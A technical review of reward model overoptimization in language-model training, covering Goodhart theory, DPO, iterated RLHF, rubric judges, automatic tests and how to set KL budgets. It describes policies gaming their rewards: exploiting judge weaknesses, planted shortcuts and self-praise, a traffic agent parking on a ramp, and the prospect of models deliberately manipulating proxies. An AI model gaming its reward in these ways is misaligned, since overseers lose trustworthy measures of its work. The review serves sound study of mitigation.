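Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that under two conditions, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any chosen level, whatever the optimization algorithm. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute the proxy omits must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns typically satisfy the first condition. Optimization trades away omitted attributes to raise the proxy, and each further loss lowers utility more as those attributes become scarce.

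This model produces both the rise and the fall, which the noise model can't. It seems to describe reasonably well a small reward model that can score tone and length but not accuracy, since space in an answer is limited. But it measures optimization in time, not KL divergence, so a developer can't use it to find the peak. A real reward model also takes the whole answer as input, so it is more likely to score accuracy wrongly than to leave it out completely.

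### Running into a wall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) offers a geometric explanation that doesn't depend on omitted features. It describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a solid shape with flat faces. Average reward is a weighted sum of the coordinates, so every reward function corresponds to a direction in this space.

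For a single prompt, the coordinates are just the probabilities of the possible responses. Take three responses: a wrong one, a good one and a padded one. Let their proxy scores be 0, 2 and 3, and their gold scores 0, 2 and 1. If training starts from equal probabilities and always moves in the direction that raises proxy reward fastest, it goes through these points:

| | Wrong | Good | Padded | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
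|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.67 | 1.00 |
| Wall | 0% | 40% | 60% | 2.60 | 1.40 |
| End | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3.00 | 1.00 |

At first, training lowers the probability of the wrong response, which raises both proxy and true reward. Once that probability reaches zero, the path hits a face of the shape. The only way left to raise proxy reward is to shift probability from the good response to the padded one, which lowers true reward even though neither reward function has changed.

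Optimization with a KL penalty follows a curved path that approaches the wall but never reaches it. As the penalty weakens, gold reward still rises, to about 1.23 in this example, and then falls back to 1.

More generally, if the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's is less than 90 degrees, true reward must rise until the path first hits a face. Each face bends the path, and true reward may start to fall after any bend. Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated environments, such as grids, trees and randomly generated decision problems, and true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 experiments. The rewards were randomly generated, so this percentage is a poor guide to how often a learned reward model will fail, but it does show that a flawed proxy doesn't always cause a fall.

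The geometry also gives a stopping rule. A developer who knows the largest possible angle between the two directions can stop training when proxy reward per unit of distance drops below a threshold set by that angle. The rule prevented every fall in true reward in the experiments, but it stopped too early in many runs and lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

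The geometry doesn't fully explain the 2022 curves. It predicts straight segments joined at corners, but Gao and colleagues saw smooth curves. Averaging over many prompts with corners in different places could produce a smooth curve, but Karwowski and colleagues didn't test this on language models.

### Can any proxy be safe?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked what a proxy would need to rule out any fall in true reward. They call a proxy unhackable if switching from one policy to another with higher proxy reward can never lower true reward.

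They give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth more to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally, and ignores the kitchen, is unhackable as long as the robot follows a fixed plan.

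This no longer holds when policies can be random. Suppose one policy always cleans the attic and nothing else, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time. The first has the higher proxy reward, 1 against 0.9, but the second has the higher true reward, 1.9 against 1. Skalse and colleagues proved that if all random policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Considering only policies with nearly the best proxy reward doesn't remove the problem.

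Language models are stochastic policies, so any realistic reward model is hackable in this sense. This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because a reward model counts as hackable if a bad pair of policies exists, even if training would never move from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition's requirement "clearly too restrictive" and argues that a useful definition needs a reasonable proxy to begin with and a threshold below which true reward counts as a failure.

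### Heavy-tailed error

In the noise model, the error was normally distributed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied heavy-tailed error, where the probability of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential function.

Suppose the chance of an error greater than x is 1/x³ for large x, so that errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion responses under the initial policy. Now suppose a new policy produces them 1% of the time, with relative probabilities otherwise unchanged. Average proxy reward rises by at least 10, because 1% of responses now score over 1,000, but the KL divergence from the initial policy is only about 0.15 nats. If the new policy instead produces errors above 100,000 once in 10,000 responses, average proxy reward still rises by at least 10, and the KL divergence is only 0.0024 nats. By going further into the tail, a policy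 can reach any average proxy reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

True reward barely changes. If it is normally distributed, the square-root ceiling limits its gain at 0.0024 nats to 0.07 standard deviations. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for this outcome, in which proxy reward is unlimited but true reward is no better than the initial policy's. A KL penalty doesn't prevent it, because the penalty is almost zero for these policies. If the error were instead normal with standard deviation 1, a proxy gain of 10 from error alone would take at least 50 nats.

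The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think proxy reward and KL divergence are more likely to grow together during training. They also studied a simpler form of optimization, which keeps only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, average true reward returns to its initial level as the threshold rises. If the error is independent and has a light enough tail, average true reward grows without limit, provided true reward has no upper bound. They proved a similar result for light-tailed, independent error as the KL penalty weakens.

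Heavy tails can therefore explain a rise followed by a fall, but only a limited fall. When error is independent of quality, a better response is always at least as likely to pass the threshold as a worse one, so selection can never reduce average quality below its starting level. The 2022 formulas allow it to fall below that level.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model built on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling, produce heavy-tailed scores. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked approximately normal, as did the Pythia model's scores for random strings of tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. The highest-scoring string they found in a separate search was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise average reward by only about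 0.02.

These tests measured the total reward, not the error, which can't be observed without knowing the true reward. A light-tailed total suggests light-tailed error, since a heavy tail in the error would otherwise have to be cancelled out by one in the true reward. But a search can't cover every possible string, and the result comes from two small models from before 2025.

### Error that depends on quality

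The theorems predict no overoptimization if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, yet Gao and colleagues observed it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the error is not independent of quality. They also say that a better search may find heavy tails, or that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed error while the open reward models do not.

Dependence alone isn't enough, however. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extended the noise model to error that is correlated with the goal. If the two are jointly normal, the expected goal still changes in proportion to the proxy, at a rate of

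(Var(X) + Cov(X, Z)) / (Var(X) + Var(Z) + 2 Cov(X, Z))

The rate is positive whenever the goal varies more than the error, but it can be negative otherwise. With a goal variance of 1, an error variance of 4 and a covariance of −1.5, it is −0.25, so the goal gets worse from the start. Either way, the result is a straight line. The curve can peak only if the relationship between the error and the goal changes along the way, which is roughly what Gao and colleagues meant by extremal Goodhart.

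A footnote by Kwa and colleagues contains a neat example. True reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exactly right for unusually good and unusually bad responses, but for those with a true reward between −1 and 1 it adds normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of quality, and its tails are light. Keeping only responses above a proxy threshold gives these averages:

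| Threshold | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 0 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.32 |

Mild selection picks out many of the genuinely good responses. Under strong selection, mediocre responses with large positive errors outnumber them, because a true reward of 4 is much rarer than an error of 4. As the threshold rises further, the average true reward slowly climbs again towards 1. The footnote gives the limit as 0, but among the mediocre responses, those with true reward closest to 1 need the smallest error to pass the threshold. Either limit supports the paper's point that unbiased, light-tailed error doesn't guarantee unlimited improvement.

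True reward can also end up below its starting level. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong one, in which it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed an example of the strong law where the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when the goal is small. Optimizing the proxy then drives the goal to its minimum. Surprisingly, this happens faster when the error's tail is lighter, so tail thickness is not a reliable measure of danger once the error depends on the goal.

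### How close theory comes to the formulas

These explanations produce curves that rise and fall, but not the particular curves that Gao and colleagues fitted. Mroueh comes closest. He assumes that the proxy overestimates gold reward by an amount that grows at least in proportion to KL divergence, at some rate δ. The ceiling on the gain in gold reward then becomes

σ√(2K) − δK

If both terms use the same KL divergence, this is √2σd − δd², the best-of-n formula with α = √2σ and β = δ.

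The match is less impressive than it looks. In Mroueh's result, the second K belongs to a different policy, the one that would be best for gold reward under the same KL penalty. The expression is also an upper limit, and actual gold reward may be well below it. He derived it for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where Gao and colleagues found a logarithm instead of a parabola. Most importantly, the growing overestimate is an assumption, but a theory of overoptimization would need to explain it.

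## Do the curves hold in other training methods and settings?

Nobody has derived the two formulas from theory, so only data supports them, and the published data came from one set of prompts and one family of models. Gao and colleagues mention that their WebGPT results looked similar, and they asked others to check different settings. Other researchers have since found the same rise and fall in several kinds of training, but they have rarely tested the formulas.

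### Training without a reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. The best-known way of doing this is direct preference optimization (DPO). It relies on a fact about RLHF with a KL penalty of strength λ: the policy that maximizes reward minus penalty gives each response a probability proportional to

initial probability × e^(r/λ)

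Turning this around gives the reward for which a given policy would be the best one:

r = λ × ln(optimized probability / initial probability) + a constant

The constant is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two of them. DPO puts this implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the policy until the formula predicts the labelers' choices well.

A smaller λ lets the policy move further. The implicit rewards of two responses must differ by 2 to predict the choice between them with 88% confidence. To reach that difference, the policy must raise the odds of the preferred response over the other by a factor of e^4 (about 55) when λ = 0.5, and by a factor of e^20 (about 485 million) when λ = 0.1.

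Direct alignment algorithms have no separate reward model to exploit, so it isn't obvious that overoptimization should occur. Rafailov and colleagues looked for it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, using three methods whose losses treat the gap between the two implicit rewards differently. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens. The loss in sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) stops falling once the gap reaches a set size, and identity preference optimization (IPO) penalizes gaps above or below a target.

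They trained Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using each method at seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with the ones in the dataset. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Runs with weak penalties did best after training on only about a quarter of the data and then got worse, so repeated passes over the same examples can't explain the decline. DPO and SLiC showed a similar pattern when they trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on Anthropic's dialogue data.

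The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately. The largest was more robust, and with IPO it hardly overoptimized. In the 2022 experiment, by contrast, policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters were optimized against the same reward model and peaked at almost the same KL divergence. In direct alignment the language model also serves as the reward model, so a larger one is probably a better proxy.

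The 2022 reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates better than a quadratic in KL divergence, but Rafailov and colleagues found that a quadratic in d, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula. These data therefore support a curve that rises and then falls as d increases, but we can't tell from them which of the two 2022 formulas is right.

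This isn't surprising, because the two formulas are similar over a limited range. A parabola fitted to the earlier reinforcement-learning example (α = 0.5, β = 0.2) at d = 2, 4, 6 and 8 differs from the curve by at most 0.11, about an eighth of the curve's height. If the curve represented a 20-point rise in win rate, the difference would be 2.5 points. That is smaller than the standard error of about 3 points in Rafailov and colleagues' evaluations, which used 256 prompts each.

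The choice of formula matters little near the peak, which is at 20 nats on the original curve and 25 on the parabola, but it matters more for extrapolation. The gain falls back to zero by 102 nats on the parabola and by 148 on the original curve.

### Why direct alignment overoptimizes

In direct alignment, the policy never generates responses during training, so it can't find unfamiliar ones by trial and error. Overoptimization must therefore have a different explanation here. Rafailov and colleagues argue that the comparisons don't fully determine the policy, because they constrain only the relative probabilities of responses in the data.

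Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, which the initial policy gives equal probability. One labeler preferred A to B, another preferred B to A, and nobody saw C. DPO's loss is at its minimum whenever A and B are equally likely. The loss is therefore the same for a policy that gives A and B 50% each as for one that gives them 1% each and C the other 98%, even if C is gibberish.

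The team also trained a small recurrent network on a toy problem with a single comparison, and all three methods moved a lot of probability to sequences outside the data. A real language model can produce far more unseen responses. Its training on ordinary text presumably makes most of the bad ones unlikely, but the loss function doesn't.

Length is an obvious possible cause of the overoptimization, since DPO tends to exaggerate labelers' preference for longer answers. The team added a length penalty to the 2.8-billion-parameter runs, but the win rate still rose and then fell, and overoptimization may have become worse. Length explained more of the implicit reward in the smaller models and in runs with tighter KL budgets. The team hypothesizes that a policy with limited capacity or a tight KL budget relies on simple features first.

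A developer also gets little warning from the usual training statistics. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy in predicting preferences was clearly related to the win rate. Detecting the peak in win rate still required a person or, in this case, GPT-4 to compare the summaries.

### Several rounds with fresh reward models

Gao and colleagues predict that k rounds with fresh reward models add βd ln k to the gold reward. This assumes that the coefficients stay constant and that the distances from each round add up, and both assumptions are doubtful. If developers keep the old comparisons and add new ones, later reward models have more data and should be harder to exploit, which would change the coefficients. The distances add up only if each round pushes the policy in the same direction. Two rounds of 9 nats each would then end at 36 nats, because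 d, the square root of the KL divergence, would go from 3 to 6. If the new reward model pushed the policy at right angles to its previous path, the total would be closer to 18 nats. Gao and colleagues based the assumption about distances on how KL divergence grew within single runs, which is weak evidence about what happens when the reward model changes.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 410-million-parameter policy and proxies of 70 million or 160 million parameters. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions, the gold model labeled pairs of answers, and the team trained a new proxy and optimized a policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps. The paper took much of its setup from *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which had also found that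 true reward rises and then falls.

Training each new proxy on all the comparisons so far and restarting the policy from the initial one worked best. In the first round, gold reward became negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward had narrowed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. In every round, the distributions of proxy and gold scores still moved apart at high KL divergence.

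Gao and colleagues' prediction, however, assumes that each round continues from the previous policy instead of restarting. Wolf and colleagues also tested this approach, and it gave the worst results. The policy overoptimized in the first two rounds, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Its answers had also become less varied, so later rounds had a narrower range of answers to learn from. Starting partway between the old and new policies helped, but the runs that had overoptimized most still didn't recover.

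This failure is consistent with the formula. With constant coefficients, a round that goes far enough to end below its starting gold reward loses the same amount each time it is repeated. The prediction concerns many short rounds that each stop while gold reward is still rising. Wolf and colleagues didn't divide a fixed distance into different numbers of rounds, so βd ln k remains untested. Their results suggest that stopping early matters more when the next round will continue from the same policy.

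### Sudden drops

The 2022 curves are smooth, which would give developers some warning before true reward falls very far. But earlier that year, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, had reported some abrupt drops. They trained reinforcement learning agents to control simulated traffic, set pandemic restrictions, dose insulin and play an Atari game, using nine flawed proxy rewards that they wrote by hand. They varied the size of the agents' neural networks, in some cases ten-thousandfold. Larger agents got lower true reward under five of the nine proxies, and the drop was abrupt under four of those five.

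In one traffic simulation, the agent controls a car that is joining a highway. The true goal is a short average commute, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Small agents merged, slowing the other traffic slightly. Agents above a certain size stopped the car on the ramp and left it there. Average speed rose because the many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, but the average commute became much longer because the people on the ramp never reached their destinations.

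These results don't directly contradict the smooth curves, because Pan and colleagues mainly compared separate agents of different sizes, while a KL curve follows one policy as it moves away from its starting point. When they varied training length in the Atari game, true reward first rose with the proxy and then fell, much as it does for language models.

The abrupt drops make it risky to apply a curve measured on a small model to a larger one. Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, neither large by current standards. They warned that more capable models might manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that this might come with sudden changes that depart from the trends they had measured.

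Pan and colleagues also tested whether distance from a trusted policy could reveal a bad one. Their detectors used measures related to KL divergence to compare how often the two policies took each action. A perfect detector would always rank a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one, and guessing would do so half the time. On a related score that combines false alarms and misses, the best result on any task was 92%, but every detector ranked bad policies above good ones less than 60% of the time on at least one task. The size of a policy's change doesn't determine whether it does harm.

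### Rubrics and AI judges

Open-ended tasks can now be rewarded using rubrics as well as reward models trained on comparisons. In rubric-based training, each prompt comes with a list of criteria, such as "mentions the maximum safe dose". A language model checks the answer against each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. This is more transparent than a single learned score, but the model can make mistakes and the list can omit relevant criteria.

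In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical and science questions using a cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini. Every 20 training steps, both this judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the models' answers to questions from a separate benchmark. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the medical benchmark score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from the cheap judge climbed to 72%. In science, the score from the stronger judge fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

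The stronger judge may also be wrong, but if it were only stricter, its score would not fall while the other judge's rose. Yang and colleagues concede that its errors could change as the policy changes, so they also looked at the answers, which had become more like templates. Their remedy is to leave out a random part of the rubric at each step, so that no criterion is a constant target. Leaving out about half reduced the fall in science from 21.5 points to 16.4.

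A stronger judge helps more. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as judge, and checked the results with a panel of three frontier models. Every 25 iterations, they measured the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

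On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The one trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended. Each configuration had only one run, so the exact steps could easily differ in a repeat.

The weak judge's own score kept rising almost to the end, so it didn't show when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues found a stopping signal in the policy itself. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, had it write answers, and measured how much less likely the same policy was to write those answers without the rubric. This estimates the KL divergence between the policy with the rubric and the policy without it, which shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In every run, the estimate came closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in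 the panel's score, so a developer could use it to decide roughly when to stop without an expensive panel.

But the panel's score was based on the rubric. When the same three models compared medical answers using the rubric, they preferred the model trained with the strong judge to the original model on 85.8% of prompts. When they compared the answers without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but much longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded the presence of something, and under 9% penalized errors or unwanted content.

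Plotting this run with the panel's rubric score as the gold reward would show almost no overoptimization. A stronger judge can correct another judge's mistakes in applying a rubric, but it can't add criteria missing from the rubric.

### Why hacking can look sudden in one plot and gradual in another

In these experiments, a policy could exploit many weaknesses at once. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a single known weakness by adding a bonus to the judge's score whenever an answer had a particular feature, such as certain words, a fixed format or praise for itself. They tried four features on each of two datasets, and the policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight cases, starting between steps 68 and 478. In five of those six, the feature then became at least 40% more common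 within 100 steps.

The timing of exploitation depended on whether the feature tended to accompany good answers early in training. In the instruction-following tasks, the favored words were slightly more common in successful answers, and exploitation began at step 116. The odds of self-praise appearing were about half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, and exploitation didn't begin until step 478.

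A sharp onset like this may seem incompatible with a smooth curve, but the difference can come entirely from the horizontal axis. Suppose a shortcut appears in one answer in 10,000 under the initial policy, and each training step multiplies its odds by 1.05. If nothing else changes, training goes like this:

| Training step | Answers with the shortcut | KL divergence (nats) | d |
|---|---|---|---|
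| 0 | 0.01% | 0 | 0 |
| 144 | 10% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 189 | 50% | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 234 | 90% | 8.0 | 2.8 |

The run shows almost no change for well over 100 training steps and then a rapid takeover, but plotted against d it is nearly a straight line from 10% to 90%. A smooth KL curve therefore doesn't guarantee a gradual decline over training time, and a developer who checks the policy only every 100 steps could miss most of the transition.

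### Automatic tests

In mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the learned reward model with a program that checks the final answer or runs tests. DeepSeek did this for R1-Zero, a reasoning model it described in January 2025. It avoided learned reward models because it found that they may be hacked in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them takes extra resources and complicates training.

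A program that compares a model's answer with the correct one gives no extra credit for length or flattery, but it checks only part of what developers want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a sound derivation and a guess with invented reasoning get the same score if both end in the right answer. The training environment can also contain loopholes that let a model get the right answer without solving the problem.

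In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on math problems whose prompts contained an exploitable shortcut, and measured true reward on problems without the shortcut. Proxy reward reached almost 0.9 within about 50 steps. True reward peaked at 0.505, fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data, and was zero after two. The model had apparently come to depend on the shortcut so completely that it could no longer solve problems without it.

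The training included a small KL penalty, which didn't prevent the collapse. The collapse didn't occur when updates were restricted to directions that the model's parameters had moved in during a short period of clean supervised training, and true reward was still above 0.5 after two passes. The experiment covers one small model and one planted loophole, so it can't show how often ordinary test suites cause such a collapse.

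Nobody appears to have fitted the 2022 formulas, or any replacement for them, to training with rubrics, AI judges or automatic tests. Experiments with these kinds of reward plot it against training steps, which can't be converted to KL divergence without measuring it. In the 2022 runs, d (the square root of the KL divergence) was roughly proportional to the number of steps, but that may not hold for other algorithms and settings. Developers using these newer kinds of reward can expect a peak but have no formula for predicting where it will be.

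## Can the curves set a KL budget?

For best-of-n and PPO against a learned reward model, developers at least have formulas to try. A developer who knew α and β could calculate where gold reward peaks and use that point as the KL budget, the largest KL divergence the policy may reach. Squaring the distance at the peak gives the budget K in nats:

Best-of-n: K = α²/(4β²)

Reinforcement learning: K = e^(2α/β − 2)

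The budget doesn't need to be very accurate. If the policy stops at c times the KL divergence of the peak, the developer still gets a share of the maximum gain equal to 2√c − c for best-of-n and √c(1 − ½ ln c) for reinforcement learning. Neither share depends on the fitted coefficients, because they cancel when each formula is divided by its value at the peak.

| KL divergence where the policy stops | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
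|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the peak's | 75% | 85% |
| Half the peak's | 91% | 95% |
| Twice the peak's | 83% | 92% |
| Four times the peak's | 0% | 61% |

Undershooting costs less than overshooting by the same factor, so a developer who is unsure should choose the smaller budget.

α and β are hard to estimate because they describe gold reward, and a developer training a real product has no gold model to provide the scores. The nearest substitute is human judgment, which is expensive. A developer who paid people to compare policies all along the curve would see the peak directly and wouldn't need a formula. The formulas could save money only if a few measurements early in training were enough to predict where the peak will come.

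That kind of extrapolation is sensitive to small measurement errors. In the reinforcement-learning example that peaks at 20 nats (α = 0.5, β = 0.2), gold reward is 0.50 at 1 nat and 0.72 at 4 nats, which is enough to recover both coefficients. If the measurement at 4 nats is 0.02 too high, the predicted peak moves to 30 nats. Training to that point loses only about 2% of the gain, because the curve is flat near its peak. If the measurement is 0.05 too high, the predicted peak moves to 60 nats and the loss is 22%. These figures also assume that the formula is exactly right.

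### Penalties and early stopping

In reinforcement learning, developers usually restrain the policy with a KL penalty instead of a hard limit. The penalty's coefficient, λ, sets the distance only indirectly. Proxy reward grows roughly as s × d, where d is the square root of the KL divergence, while the penalty is λd². The difference between them is largest at d = s/(2λ), which is a KL divergence of s²/(4λ²). With s = 1, a coefficient of 0.1 lets the policy reach 25 nats, and a coefficient of 0.05 lets it reach 100. These distances change with s, so a team whose reward model has a different s would get a different KL budget from the same coefficient.

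Gao and colleagues tested several KL penalty strengths on a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with a reward model of the same size. At any given KL divergence, gold reward was the same whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a lower KL divergence, much like stopping the run at that point. The penalty also raised proxy reward at a given KL divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. For this reason, the team used no penalty in its other runs.

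A reader on LessWrong found this surprising because, if proxy reward differed and gold reward didn't, the penalized and unpenalized runs must have learned different policies that the gold model happened to rate equally. Gao and colleagues replied that they had no great explanation. They guessed that runs with a stronger penalty take many more steps to reach the same distance, and that the extra steps "do something weird". They had seen the same result in other environments, but some hyperparameter settings didn't produce it, and they were less confident in it than in the paper's other results.

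It also seems to conflict with *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT. Human ratings were best with a KL penalty coefficient of around 0.01 to 0.02, and poor at 0 and 2. But we would expect this if the penalty works like early stopping and all the runs are about equally long, because the policy would go past the peak without a penalty and barely leave its starting point with a very strong one. The comparison doesn't show whether stopping the unpenalized run earlier would have worked just as well.

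*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) provides better evidence against the early-stopping view. It tested reference resets, in which the developer periodically replaces the reference policy with the current policy, so the penalty measures distance from a more recent starting point. It compared this method with keeping the original reference and gradually reducing the penalty coefficient.

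In theory, resetting the reference policy each round and shrinking the KL coefficient lead to the same policy. As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy under a penalty of strength λ weights each response's reference probability by e^(r/λ). After i rounds with resets, the weight becomes e^(ir/λ), the same as for the original reference with a coefficient of λ/i. In practice, resets gave a better trade-off between gold reward and KL divergence than the shrinking coefficient, which did better than a fixed one. The paper's explanation is that resets keep the policy close to the good region it found in the previous round. If so, gold reward depends on the path a policy takes during training as well as its distance from the original reference, and no single curve can set the KL budget for every kind of penalty.

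### Different methods spend KL differently

A KL budget set for best-of-n also doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for the same gain, and that overoptimization sets in at a larger KL divergence. They suggest this is because best-of-n searches close to the initial policy, while each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy the previous step produced.

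One problem is that KL divergence counts every change to the policy, including changes nobody cares about. Suppose the initial policy makes ten independent choices of style, each split evenly between two options, such as opening an answer with "Sure" or "Certainly". If training makes it always pick the same option, each choice adds ln 2 nats, for a total of 6.9. Best-of-n would need about 2,800 samples per answer to reach that divergence, yet the answers are no better or worse. Conversely, as Gao and colleagues point out, a well-targeted change can alter behavior substantially while adding little KL divergence. If the reward model's error is heavy-tailed, a policy within even a tiny KL budget can have a very high proxy reward and no real improvement.

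The two methods look more alike when we plot gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL divergence, although reinforcement learning starts with a wider gap between the two rewards and then peaks at a higher gold reward. Still, proxy reward may be better than KL divergence for comparing how hard policies have been optimized across methods, and developers can track it during training without extra computation.

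### Limits on KL divergence

Developers were setting KL budgets before anyone had fitted a curve. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a controller that adjusts the penalty's coefficient during training to hold the policy near a target KL divergence. At each update it calculates the relative error

(current KL − target KL) / target KL

and caps it at 20% in either direction. A positive error raises the coefficient and a negative one lowers it. With a target of 10 nats, for example, a policy at 11 nats has an error of 10%, and a policy at 15 nats has an error of 50%, which the cap reduces to 20%. The purpose was to make experiments comparable, because runs with the same coefficient but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances. The controller can hold a policy to a budget, but someone still has to choose the target.

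Some teams have chosen a KL budget from experience. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024), which trained models to write in particular styles, used an adaptive penalty and discarded every run that ended with a KL divergence above 20, because larger values tended to come with repetitive reward hacking. That cutoff is close to the turning point of around 10 nats that OpenAI had reported for its own tasks, but the models and rewards were different, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

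The controller can also cause problems. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a PPO run with adaptive control in which the reward began to fall midway. The policy had moved so far that the penalty dominated the reward. PPO without KL control reached a higher reward, but with a much larger KL divergence. That reward came from the model used in training, so the comparison doesn't show which policy was better.

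### Limits on the proxy reward

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) set a target for the proxy reward instead of a KL budget, and trained the policy to minimize KL divergence while meeting that target. They borrowed the 2022 paper's idea that KL divergence is a resource to use sparingly.

The team used GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations. The reward had two components. METEOR measures how closely the wording of a reply matches a reference reply, allowing for synonyms, and an intent score measures whether the two replies have the same purpose, such as asking a question. In place of human ratings, the team averaged several other automatic measures of the text's quality and diversity.

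When they trained policies on either component alone, the evaluation score rose and then fell. They call the component's value at the turning point its proxy point. The two components are correlated, so raising one also affects the other. They therefore fitted a surface to the evaluation scores from all the runs and found the pair of values at its highest point. This pair differed from the two separate proxy points and worked better as a target.

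Each component had a weight that could change during training. In the most successful version, the weight rose when the component was below its target and could become negative when the component was above it. This version scored higher than ordinary PPO with fixed weights, even though the team had chosen those weights from ten preliminary runs, as many as it had used to find the proxy points. It was also more stable when training lasted three times as long. Setting the targets 10% too low made the evaluation score level off early, and setting them 10% too high also reduced it.

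The first version of the method needs several complete runs to find the proxy points. Moskovitz and colleagues also developed a version that searches for them within a single run by periodically checking the evaluation score and adjusting the targets. This saves compute, but they acknowledge that every version still needs some access to the true objective. They also note that the range of workable targets was small in this task, so the search had a moderate chance of starting near a good answer.

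*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) later applied the method to a 7-billion-parameter policy with a learned reward model, with less encouraging results. The method held proxy reward near its target, but gold reward kept changing. Many policies have the same proxy reward, and training can drift from one to another. A limit on proxy reward is therefore no more reliable than a limit on KL divergence if training continues after the policy reaches the limit.

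### Calibrating best-of-n

For best-of-n, the developer only has to choose n, which doesn't require changing the model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines the hacking threshold as the point beyond which true reward falls while proxy reward and KL divergence keep rising. The paper's algorithm, HedgeTune, estimates this threshold from a sample of responses that have both proxy and true scores.

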